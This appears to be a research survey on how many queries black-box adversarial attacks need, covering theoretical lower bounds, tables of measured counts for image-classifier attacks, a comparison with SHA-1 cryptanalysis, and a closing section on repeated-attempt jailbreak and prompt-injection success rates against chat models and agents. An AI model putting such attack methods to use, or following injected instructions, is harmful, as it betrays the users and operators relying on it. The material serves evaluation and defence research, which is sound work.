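Głuch and Urbanke consider a typical trained classifier instead of the worst case. A learning algorithm trains a two-class classifier *f*_S on a set *S* of *m* random examples. The attacker knows the algorithm and the data distribution, but not *S* or any random choices made during training. After at most *q* yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a perturbation function *p*, a rule that moves each possible input by at most ε. This setup resembles training a surrogate on the target's answers and then attacking without further queries.

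Let AR(*f*_S, *p*) be the share of inputs that *f*_S gets wrong after *p* has moved them, and AR(*f*_S, ε) the largest share possible with full knowledge of *f*_S. In this notation, *p* does enough damage to *f*_S if

AR(*f*_S, *p*) ≥ ½ · AR(*f*_S, ε)

As before, the query complexity is the smallest *q* with which some attack achieves this with probability at least 0.99.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible outcomes of an attack. Each yes-or-no answer splits the attack into two branches, so *q* queries lead to at most 2^*q* endings, each with its own fixed *p*. Let *P* be the highest probability with which any single *p*, chosen in advance, does enough damage to a randomly trained classifier. The whole attack then succeeds with a probability of at most 2^*q* · *P*. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of κ, it follows that

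*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/*P*).

Głuch and Urbanke derive the same bound from entropy, which measures the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a random outcome. If the decision boundary varies unpredictably from one training sample to the next, its entropy is high, no fixed *p* works often, and the attacker needs more queries.

The bound is logarithmic, so it grows slowly as *P* shrinks. If the best fixed *p* works against one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To guarantee at least 1,000 queries, *P* would have to be below about 2^−1,000.

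### Nearest neighbours on two intervals

Głuch and Urbanke first apply the bound to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The two classes lie on parallel intervals of length *m*, a distance *z* apart, and the classifier has about 2*m* training examples. The attacker may move each point by *z*/10.

The lower class's region bulges into the gap between two neighbouring examples on the upper interval when they are far apart. The bulge comes within the attacker's reach only if the gap is at least about 1.8*z* long. Large gaps occur at random places, and an attacker who finds one learns little about where the others are. The probability that a fixed *p* does nearly as much damage as a white-box attack therefore falls exponentially with *m*, and taking the logarithm gives a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to *m*.

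The query count is very different for another learning algorithm on the same data. If the classifier is a straight line between the intervals, two binary searches are enough to locate it, however many training examples there were. Here the query count depends on how the model was trained, since the minimum over all attacks differs between the two algorithms. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, would have no adversarial examples within *z*/10 once *m* is large. Its query complexity is zero, because the attacker only has to achieve half of the possible damage, and no damage is possible. A query complexity of zero can therefore mean complete robustness, for which Q\* would be infinite.

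### A quadratic network on two spheres

In the second task, the classes are two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a small neural network that squares the values in its hidden layer, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment that Głuch and Urbanke cite, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10^−20 after training on a million examples with *d* = 500, but changes of about 0.18 to the inputs could make it misclassify half of them.

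Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound proportional to *d* for a simpler case, in which all the errors lie in one cap covering 1% of one sphere and pointing in a random direction. They also give an attack whose query count is proportional to *d*. It queries random points on both spheres, averages the misclassified ones to estimate the cap's direction, and moves every input in that direction.

The attack and the lower bound cover different shares of the white-box damage. The attack achieves half of it, while the lower bound applies to attackers who want a larger share, which the proof does not specify. The result for nearest neighbours also replaces one half with an unspecified share. For the actual network, the bound is a conjecture, based on the idea that more complicated errors should be harder to find. An ellipsoid takes about *d*² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect roughly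 *d*² queries to be enough to attack it.

They also prove a bound that increases with accuracy:

*q* ≥ log₂(η/(3*C*δ)).

Here δ is the error rate without an attack and η is the share of inputs that a white-box attacker can break. At most a share *C*δ of the classifiers trained on different samples may misclassify any given point within the attacker's reach, so the constant *C* limits how predictable the errors are. With δ = 10^−20, η = 1/2 and *C* = 1, the attacker needs at least 64 queries. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If the theorem extended to 1,000 classes, that error rate would give a bound of less than one query, even with η = *C* = 1.

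### The information limit

A label from *K* classes carries at most log₂ *K* bits, so each query can split the attack into *K* branches instead of two. The bound then becomes

*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/*P*) / log₂ *K*.

With 1,000 labels, the 20 queries in the one-in-a-million example fall to two.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply a similar limit to attackers who try to learn something hidden from a language model. Suppose the attacker has to identify one of *N* equally likely secrets, and each answer reveals at most *I* bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

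*q* ≥ ((1 − κ) log₂ *N* − 1) / *I*.

The paper's simpler main formula, log₂(1/κ)/*I*, cannot hold in general. If one answer reveals a yes-or-no secret, *I* is 1 and a single query is enough, but with κ = 0.01 the formula would require seven.

The lower bound depends greatly on what the attacker has to learn. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 800 million bits if each takes 32 bits. Recovering arbitrary weights from labels alone would take at least about 80 million queries. But an attacker needs only one image that the network gets wrong, not the weights, and many different images will do.

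The information limit can also be far below the number of queries an attack needs. Suppose the only adversarial example is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places, and a query reveals only whether it hit the right place. Succeeding with probability 0.99 takes 990 queries, because each query rules out one place. The formula with yes-or-no answers gives ten, because it counts every answer as a full bit, but each answer in a long run of "no" carries far less information. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar argument to evaluators looking for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour. If each random test input has a 0.1% chance of being a trigger, they need 1,000 queries on average to find one, and 2,996 for a 95% probability of success.

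### What the attacker already knows

A transfer attack provides a fixed *p* without any queries to the target. If this *p* does enough damage to half of the networks that the target's training procedure might produce, *P* is at least 1/2. The bound is then at most log₂(0.99/0.5), which guarantees only one query. Transfer between networks also weakens the bound based on accuracy, because many networks then misclassify the same images, so *C* must be large.

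*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a surrogate model to find the starting point for a decision-based attack on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. This reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and the attack succeeded on half of the test images within 12 queries. For an attacker with that surrogate, the lower bound for a typical test image therefore cannot be far above 12. A higher bound might hold for an attacker without it, but the target's owner rarely knows which surrogates an attacker has.

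### Attacks that never miss

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* considers an outside examiner who wants to measure a classifier's robustness by querying its labels. Suppose the classifier divides a plane with a straight line, and the attacker may move a point anywhere within a diamond around it. To tell whether the attacker can change the point's label, the examiner needs only the labels of the point and the diamond's four corners, since a line that cuts the diamond must separate at least one corner from the rest.

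If the permitted region is a disc, no finite number of queries is always enough, because a line can cut off a sliver between any two points the examiner has checked. The task becomes possible if the examiner may give either answer when the nearest error is between 1 and 1 + γ away. A polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ then replaces the diamond. It needs 23 corners for γ = 0.01, and the number of corners grows in proportion to 1/√γ as γ shrinks. But this tolerance doesn't help if a classifier labels a single point in the plane differently from all the others, because the examiner can always miss that point.

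Ashtiani and colleagues define a perfect attack as one that, against any classifier in a given family, finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. They prove that if a perfect attack needs only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the permitted region, then robust classifiers in that family can be learned from relatively few examples. The family must also meet a technical condition on how far its training data can be compressed and contain a classifier that makes no errors even under attack.

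The proof adds the attack's queries to the training set. If the learned classifier labels all of them correctly, the attack finds no adversarial example, and because the attack is perfect, none exists for those training inputs. Robust learning then becomes ordinary learning with a few times as many points. Therefore, if robust learning needs far more data than this, no perfect attack can use only a few queries per input.

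This gives an indirect lower bound, but only for attacks that never miss an adversarial example. HopSkipJumpAttack and Square Attack both miss some, so the bound doesn't apply to them. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also proves lower bounds on queries, but they apply to queries made by a learner to become robust, not to an attacker's queries.

### Why a convergence rate is not a lower bound

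Work on gradient-free optimisation also produces formulas for the number of queries. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most *M*, the starting loss is *G* above its minimum, and the search should reach a point where the gradient's length is at most *g*. With exact gradients, 2*MG*/*g*² steps are enough. A random direction captures on average only 1/*d* of the gradient's squared length, so testing one direction per step takes *d* times as many steps. At two queries per step, the total is

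4*dMG*/*g*².

All else being equal, the cat photograph would therefore need 49 times as many queries as a CIFAR-10 image. Yet Square Attack averaged only 73 queries on ResNet-50. It uses the structure of images and stops at the first wrong label.

The formula is an upper bound for one algorithm on smooth functions, so another algorithm can need far fewer queries without contradicting it. Like Square Attack's convergence result, it doesn't guarantee an adversarial example. The limit to one algorithm is easy to miss because "query complexity" is used in two ways. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which proposes a defence, argues that slower convergence increases an attack's "query complexity". That argument applies to attacks that follow estimated gradients, whereas Głuch and Urbanke use the term for a minimum over all attacks.

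Optimisation theory also has lower bounds that hold for all algorithms, but they usually concern the hardest function in a large class. A trained network is one particular function and may be much easier to attack.

### What is missing for trained image networks

Applying the entropy bound to ResNet-50 requires an upper limit on *P* for networks trained on ImageNet, which experiments can't easily provide. Testing a perturbation function on many retrained networks gives only a lower limit on *P*, because a better function may exist. Measured query counts have the same problem, because a better attack may exist.

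Sampling also limits how small a probability an experiment can establish. Even testing a million retrained networks could not establish that a given perturbation function succeeds much less often than once in a million, so the resulting lower bound could not be much above 20 yes-or-no queries. Proving that an attack needs thousands of queries would require a mathematical analysis of training, which so far exists only for much simpler learners such as nearest neighbours.

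A defence could instead create the uncertainty deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe one that adds randomness to any accurate two-class classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The attacker then needs a number of queries proportional to *s*/(√*d* · ε), where *s* is the separation between the classes. If the unspecified constant is taken to be 1, ε would have to be less than *s*/388,000 to guarantee 1,000 queries for an image the size of the cat photograph.

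## The fall in query counts since 2017 and the comparison with cryptanalysis

There is no useful lower bound for trained image networks, so the history of measured query counts is the best clue to how far those counts still are above Q\*. By most accounts, they have fallen a long way. Debenedetti and colleagues write that Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks cut this number by one to three orders of magnitude. Maho and colleagues describe a fall from about a million queries per image to tens of thousands, then thousands, and then fewer than 1,000 for SurFree and RayS in 2020.

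Much of the fall in query counts in these accounts comes from a change in when experimenters stop counting. The rest of the fall varies a great deal with the norm, the attacker's goal and the target. The accounts therefore don't show that the early counts are almost worthless as descriptions of the networks tested, as a thousandfold fall on unchanged networks would.

### Counts for ImageNet attacks by year

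The first table covers untargeted score-based attacks. Its first four rows come from *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019), which introduces the ZO-ADMM attack and counts queries up to the first success. The next four rows are results on ResNet-50 from *Square Attack*. TREMBA learned from a surrogate model and attacked the smaller ResNet-34.

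| Year | Attack | Norm and ε | Success rate | Average queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | ℓ2, no common limit | 90% | 15,631 | *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* |
| 2018 | NES | ℓ2, no common limit | 100% | 4,785 | Same |
| 2018 | Bandits | ℓ2, no common limit | 94% | 1,259 | Same |
| 2019 | ZO-ADMM | ℓ2, no common limit | 98% | 891 | Same |
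| 2018 | Bandits | ℓ2, 5 | 93.2% | 939 | *Square Attack* |
| 2019 | Square Attack | ℓ2, 5 | 99.3% | 616 | *Square Attack* |
| 2018 | Bandits | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.6% | 727 | *Square Attack* |
| 2019 | Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100% | 73 | *Square Attack* |
| 2019 | TREMBA | ℓ∞, 0.05 | At least 99% | 27 | *Back in Black* |

In the first four rows, the query count falls by a factor of 17.5 in two years. The fall was larger in targeted attacks, from 2.11 million queries for ZOO to 16,058 for ZO-ADMM. But *Back in Black* points out that ZO-ADMM doesn't limit how much it changes the picture, and an attack can succeed in fewer queries if it may change the picture more. ZOO's count also depends heavily on when the attack is stopped. It averaged 15,631 queries to its first success here, but its original evaluation let it continue for up to 384,000 queries to make the change smaller.

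With ε fixed, Square Attack needed a tenth as many queries as Bandits under the ℓ∞ norm but about two-thirds as many under the ℓ2 norm. The average ℓ∞ query count for attackers without a surrogate seems to have fallen little since Square Attack. RIBA, a competitor from 2026, still averages more queries than Square Attack on ImageNet.

The record for decision-based attacks is longer and more confusing. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports mean distances after fixed numbers of queries. For its attacks, the second table gives the range of query counts in which the mean distance falls below 16.4, which the paper counts as a success on images 299 pixels wide. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many queries a targeted attack needs to break 20% of the images.

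| Year | Attack | Goal, norm and threshold | Network | Share broken at that count | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Boundary Attack | Untargeted, ℓ2, convergence | ResNet-50 | – | 1,200,000 | Brendel and colleagues |
| 2017 | Boundary Attack | Untargeted, ℓ2, 10 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 4,555 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2018 | Opt Attack | Untargeted, ℓ2, 10 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 9,731 | Same |
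| 2019 | Sign-OPT | Untargeted, ℓ2, 10 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 2,873 | Same |
| 2019 | HopSkipJumpAttack | Untargeted, ℓ2, 10 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 1,752 | Same |
| 2019 | HopSkipJumpAttack | Untargeted, ℓ2, mean of 16.4 | Inception-v4 | – | 6,000–8,000 | Xu and colleagues |
| 2020 | QEBA | Untargeted, ℓ2, mean of 16.4 | Inception-v4 | – | Just over 2,000 | Same |
| 2025 | ARS-OPT-S | Untargeted, ℓ2, mean of 16.4 | Inception-v4 | – | 2,000–4,000 | Same |
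| 2025 | PARS-OPT, two surrogates | Untargeted, ℓ2, mean of 16.4 | Inception-v4 | – | Under 2,000 | Same |
| 2019 | HopSkipJumpAttack | Untargeted, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 3,591 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 2020 | RayS | Untargeted, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 328 | Same |
| 2020 | RayS | Untargeted, ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 263 | Liu and colleagues |
| 2024 | ADBA | Untargeted, ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 102 | Same |
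| 2026 | DPAttack | Untargeted, ℓ∞, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 50% | 39 | Same |
| 2019 | HopSkipJumpAttack | Targeted, ℓ∞, 0.2 | DenseNet-121 | 20% | 1,557 | Yuan and colleagues |
| 2026 | GuidedRay | Targeted, ℓ∞, 0.2 | DenseNet-121 | 20% | 641 | Same |

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack each succeeded on all 200 images within 5,000 queries, so survivorship bias does not affect their medians.

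### How much of the fall survives a fixed threshold

The first two rows of the second table describe the same attack on the same architecture, yet their query counts differ by a factor of 263. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack until its images stopped improving, while Debenedetti and colleagues stopped counting when half of the images were within an ℓ2 distance of 10.

Measuring the fall in bits makes it easy to split into parts, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The count fell from 1.2 million queries for Boundary Attack to 1,752 for HopSkipJumpAttack, a factor of 685, or 9.4 bits. The change of stopping point, with any change in the code, accounts for 8.0 bits, and the better attack accounts for the other 1.4. If the starting figure is 100,000 instead, the total is 5.8 bits, and the better attack still accounts for 1.4. At this threshold, three attacks published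 over two years reduced the count by a factor of 2.6.

A distance of 10 is a loose threshold, though, which makes slow attacks look better. Chen and colleagues found that Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach a median distance of 2.71 on ResNet-50, while HopSkipJumpAttack needed between 1,000 and 5,000. At that distance, the fall is 2.0 to 4.3 bits. The two laboratories disagree about Boundary Attack's speed, so neither estimate of the fall is firm.

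Tuning may explain some of the remaining difference, since Debenedetti and colleagues used tuned settings for HopSkipJumpAttack but not for Boundary Attack. New attacks usually benefit from such an imbalance because their designers know how to set them up and have less reason to tune competing attacks.

Comparing new attacks with a poorly performing baseline can exaggerate the fall even more. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack broke only 21% of images within 5,000 queries at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and Yuan and colleagues report 19.2% at a limit of 0.03 on a different network. Both results are hard to reconcile with those of Debenedetti and colleagues, in whose tests the attack brought half of the images within 8/255 (about 0.031) in 3,591 queries. The newer tests may have run the ℓ2 version of the attack and then applied an ℓ∞ limit to its output, but this is a guess.

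The evidence for a fall in query counts is strongest for ℓ∞ attacks. RayS needed one eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJumpAttack when the same laboratory tested both at the same threshold. In earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues, Boundary Attack took between 5,000 and 20,000 queries to reach 8/255, roughly 15 to 60 times as many as RayS. Query counts for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks therefore seem to have fallen by one to nearly two orders of magnitude between 2017 and 2020. Some of this fall reflects specialisation, since Boundary Attack was an ℓ2 method and RayS works only under the ℓ∞ norm.

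### Accelerated ray search

Like Opt Attack and Sign-OPT, the ARS-OPT attack of Xu and colleagues looks for the direction θ in which the decision boundary lies closest to the original photograph. The older attacks estimate how this distance changes around the current direction, then step downhill. ARS-OPT also keeps a second direction *m*, which accumulates the trend of past steps, and makes its estimate at a point between the two:

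θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + α*m*.

The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard tool in optimisation. If the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, the gap to the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*² after *T* steps of an idealised version of the attack. The corresponding bound for Sign-OPT is proportional to (ln *T*)/*T*. Nobody has shown that the distance to a real network's boundary is convex, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 and on a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer.

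| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (2019) | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| QEBA (2020) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Acceleration alone, as in ARS-OPT, helped very little on Inception-v4, where it was slightly ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries and slightly behind at every later checkpoint. On the Swin Transformer, it reduced the distance by about a quarter. ARS-OPT-S adds a much older technique, drawing its random directions on a coarse grid of 56 × 56 pixels, which roughly halved the distance on both networks.

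QEBA also searches a smaller space, and on Inception-v4 it beat the newer ARS-OPT-S at all five query counts tested. This comparison therefore shows no progress on that network in five years for untargeted ℓ2 attacks without surrogates. On the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT-S is clearly better, so results from either network alone would be a poor guide to progress on the other.

PARS-OPT gets much of its advantage from surrogate gradients, which it adds to the directions it tests. Against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images within 10,000 queries, while PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 78.8%. PARS-OPT is better only for attackers who have the surrogates, so its query count bounds a different Q\* from ARS-OPT's.

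### DPAttack and very small budgets

DPAttack searches sign patterns as RayS does, but starts from a better one. It divides the photograph into small blocks and applies the transform used in JPEG compression to measure how strongly each spatial frequency varies across them. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses the sign of each value as its starting pattern, which takes no queries. In tests on ResNet-50, the boundary lay at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.533 along RayS's starting direction and 0.069 along DPAttack's, which is close to the limit of 0.05.

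The search then flips whole runs of values with the same sign instead of cutting the pattern into fixed blocks. On ImageNet, this reduces the number of units to search from 150,528 separate values to about 6,000 to 20,000 runs. The changes to the starting point and the search help mainly when used together. On a vision transformer with a budget of 500 queries, the success rate was 75.5% with neither change, 75.5% with either one alone and 85.5% with both.

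Liu and colleagues tested budgets as low as five queries. One version of DPAttack uses a block size fixed in advance, and the other chooses a size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary network.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
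| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed block size was the one with the highest average success rate across the budgets. An attacker would have to use queries to find it, and the 20.5% success rate at five queries does not count them. The version of the attack that chooses the block size within its query budget cannot succeed with five queries.

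Square Attack averages 73 queries in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with scores, and DPAttack has a median of 39 in attacks that see only labels. *Blacklight* stated in 2020 that even the most efficient attacks send thousands of queries, which was already untrue for the first kind of attack and is now untrue for the second.

From RayS to DPAttack, the median query count fell from 263 to 39, a factor of 6.7, but the mean fell only from 522 to 180, a factor of 2.9. A good starting direction breaks the easy images almost at once but helps less with the hard ones. Adversarial training reduces DPAttack's advantage further. On an adversarially trained WideResNet with a limit of 1,000 queries, RayS broke 44.5% of ImageNet images, ADBA 45.0% and the better version of DPAttack 50.5%. DPAttack broke only 12 more images than RayS out of 200, so six years of work on this type of attack made little difference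 against the robust network.

### GuidedRay and targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to find a direction that leads to one particular label before it can shorten the distance. GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class, such as a fire engine, and records whether each colour value is higher or lower than in the picture of the cat. It varies the fire engine picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and uses one query to test each resulting direction. When a direction leads to the label "fire engine", the attack switches to RayS's search.

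With one reference picture per image, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet images within 5,000 queries, and the successes took a median of 644.5 queries. Its limit of 0.2, or 51 steps of 255, allows changes that anyone would see. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack found a usable starting direction 42.0% of the time within 10,000 queries. Since that is barely above the overall success rate, most failures probably happened before the attack began searching for a smaller change.

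Increasing the number of reference pictures to 30 per target class greatly raised the success rate within 5,000 queries, to 77.4%. The network and the search stayed the same, and the attacker only needed more photographs.

In untargeted attacks on ImageNet at a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay only tied with RayS, with success rates of 93.9% and 93.4% within 5,000 queries. DPAttack's results at a slightly looser limit make it unlikely that the query counts of untargeted attacks had reached a floor by 2020, though the tie alone might suggest it.

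### Sixty-three bits for a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. A collision is two different files with the same fingerprint. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files, a generic search finds a collision after about 2^80 evaluations, not 2^160. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed fewer than 2^69. In 2017 researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, after a computation equivalent to about 2^63 evaluations.

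The table puts these figures beside the falls in query counts.

| Target and threshold | From | To | Fall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision | Generic search, 2^80 | 2005 attack, 2^69 | 11 |
| SHA-1 collision | 2005 attack, 2^69 | 2017 collision, 2^63 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, labels, changed stopping point | Boundary Attack, 1,200,000 | HopSkipJumpAttack, 1,752 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, labels, ℓ2, 10 | Boundary Attack, 4,555 | HopSkipJumpAttack, 1,752 | 1.4 |
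| ResNet-50, labels, ℓ∞, 8/255 | HopSkipJumpAttack, 3,591 | RayS, 328 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50, labels, ℓ∞, 0.05 | RayS, 263 | DPAttack, 39 | 2.8 |
| ResNet-50, scores, ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bandits, 727 | Square Attack, 73 | 3.3 |

In both fields, the best known attack sets the figure. A figure based on a working attack cannot rise unless the target changes, but it can fall sharply, even in a mature field. SHA-1's figure fell by 17 bits, a factor of about 130,000, with no change to the function. No query count in the table fell by as much at a fixed threshold.

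Query counts are in one respect more reliable than cryptanalysts' estimates of operation counts, because researchers normally obtain a query count by running the attack. The 2^69 figure was an estimate for a computation that nobody had carried out, and such estimates can be wrong. In 2009 a group of cryptanalysts claimed a collision attack on SHA-1 with about 2^52 operations, then withdrew the claim.

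Query counts started at a much lower level than the work needed to break SHA-1. SHA-1's designers chose the length of the fingerprint, which set the work of a generic search at 80 bits and gave cryptanalysts a standard to measure a break against. Nobody designed ResNet-50 to withstand a particular number of queries. Boundary Attack's count of 4,555 is about 12 bits, and DPAttack's 39 is just over 5. Even after SHA-1 had lost 17 bits, breaking it took one of the largest computations ever carried out. At 1,800 queries a minute, the fall from RayS to DPAttack shortens a typical attack from nine seconds to just over one. The count also can't fall much further, and counts of a few dozen queries make it hard to tell one ordinary network from another.

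### One function and many networks

Everyone who attacks SHA-1 attacks the same published function, and anyone can check a collision in seconds by hashing two files. Maho and colleagues repeat a common observation in their field, that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. They blame the many parameters of an attack, which papers rarely specify. The second table above has a similar problem, since it covers nine years only by combining results from three networks and several thresholds, so only comparisons within one laboratory are safe. RobustBench comes closest to a set of agreed problems, with shared models and fixed limits, but it ranks models by accuracy, not queries.

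Cryptographic algorithms also receive far more expert attention than trained networks. Cryptanalysts spent more than twenty years on SHA-1, and a high work factor is good evidence of security because many capable people have tried to lower it. A trained network is usually tested with only a handful of existing attacks, often at default settings, and most commercial models probably get less public testing than that. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 attacks, but they were testing existing programs rather than making a long effort to break one network. The fields do share some researchers, including Wang and Yu, who worked on the 2005 attack on SHA-1 and are among the eight researchers behind GuidedRay.

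SHA-1 has also stayed the same since 1995, while image classifiers change constantly, so published query counts can rise even as attacks improve. DPAttack averaged 180 queries on ResNet-50 and broke every image within 3,000. Against a large CLIP model, tested on a different set of photographs, it averaged 1,555 and had to be allowed up to 40,000 to break every image. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks took from a few thousand to 30,000–40,000 queries, and that Opt Attack and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. MCG, which uses surrogate models, did best, with a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on an ordinary ResNet-50.

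An advance against SHA-1 affected everyone who used it, because they all used the same function. But two networks called ResNet-50 are different targets if their weights differ. In ROBIC, the adversarial examples SurFree found for the timm version were more than one and a half times as far from the original images as those it found for the torchvision version.

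## Counting attempts against language models

Evaluators of chat models usually fix a number of attempts, *k*, and report the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. Researchers often write this share as ASR@*k*, for attack success rate. Evaluators seldom report how many queries an attack needed, but plotting ASR@*k* against *k* gives the same success curve as for image classifiers. The *k* at which the curve reaches 50% corresponds to a median query count.

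Attacks on language models are different because there is no ε and usually no single correct answer. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something that an agent (a model that can use tools) will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows it.

### If every attempt had the same chance

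Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that 90 attempts raise a 1% success rate to about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective. In this model, the median number of queries to the first success is 69 and the mean is 100. The value of *p* would determine the success rate for any number of attempts *k*, and an evaluator could measure *p* at any *k*.

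Published results let us check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for an Anthropic model, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The technology news site VentureBeat gives them at 1 and 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, covers a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks come from a competition to break models in 28 scenarios, and the testers kept those that worked on many models. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

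| Model | Test | *k* | One attempt | *k* attempts | Predicted for *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, older benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
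| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, newer benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, and the gap is widest at large *k*. Anthropic ran the newer benchmark on its own models without additional safeguards. It ran the benchmark on competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

Few developers publish curves showing how an attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Llama, only Anthropic's showed this for prompt injection, while OpenAI gave a single score.

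### Test cases that differ in difficulty

An average of 1% can hide very different test cases. If half of the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, the curve can't rise above 50%. In general, if request *i* has success probability *pᵢ* and the average is *p̄*, then for *k* > 1

average of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k* ≥ (1 − *p̄*)^*k*.

The left side is the share of requests still unbroken, so differences in difficulty can only lower the curve relative to the prediction. The table compares three ways of reaching the same 1%.

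| Success probability of each request | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for all | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% for half, 0% for half | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

The last row follows a model by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *k*, this gives

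ASR@*k* ≈ 1 − *C* · *k*^(−α),

where *C* depends on α and β. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α), or about 0.79 in this example. Under the independence model, it would shrink far faster.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, applying the independence formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that if the first 100 attempts at a request fail, all later attempts will fail too.

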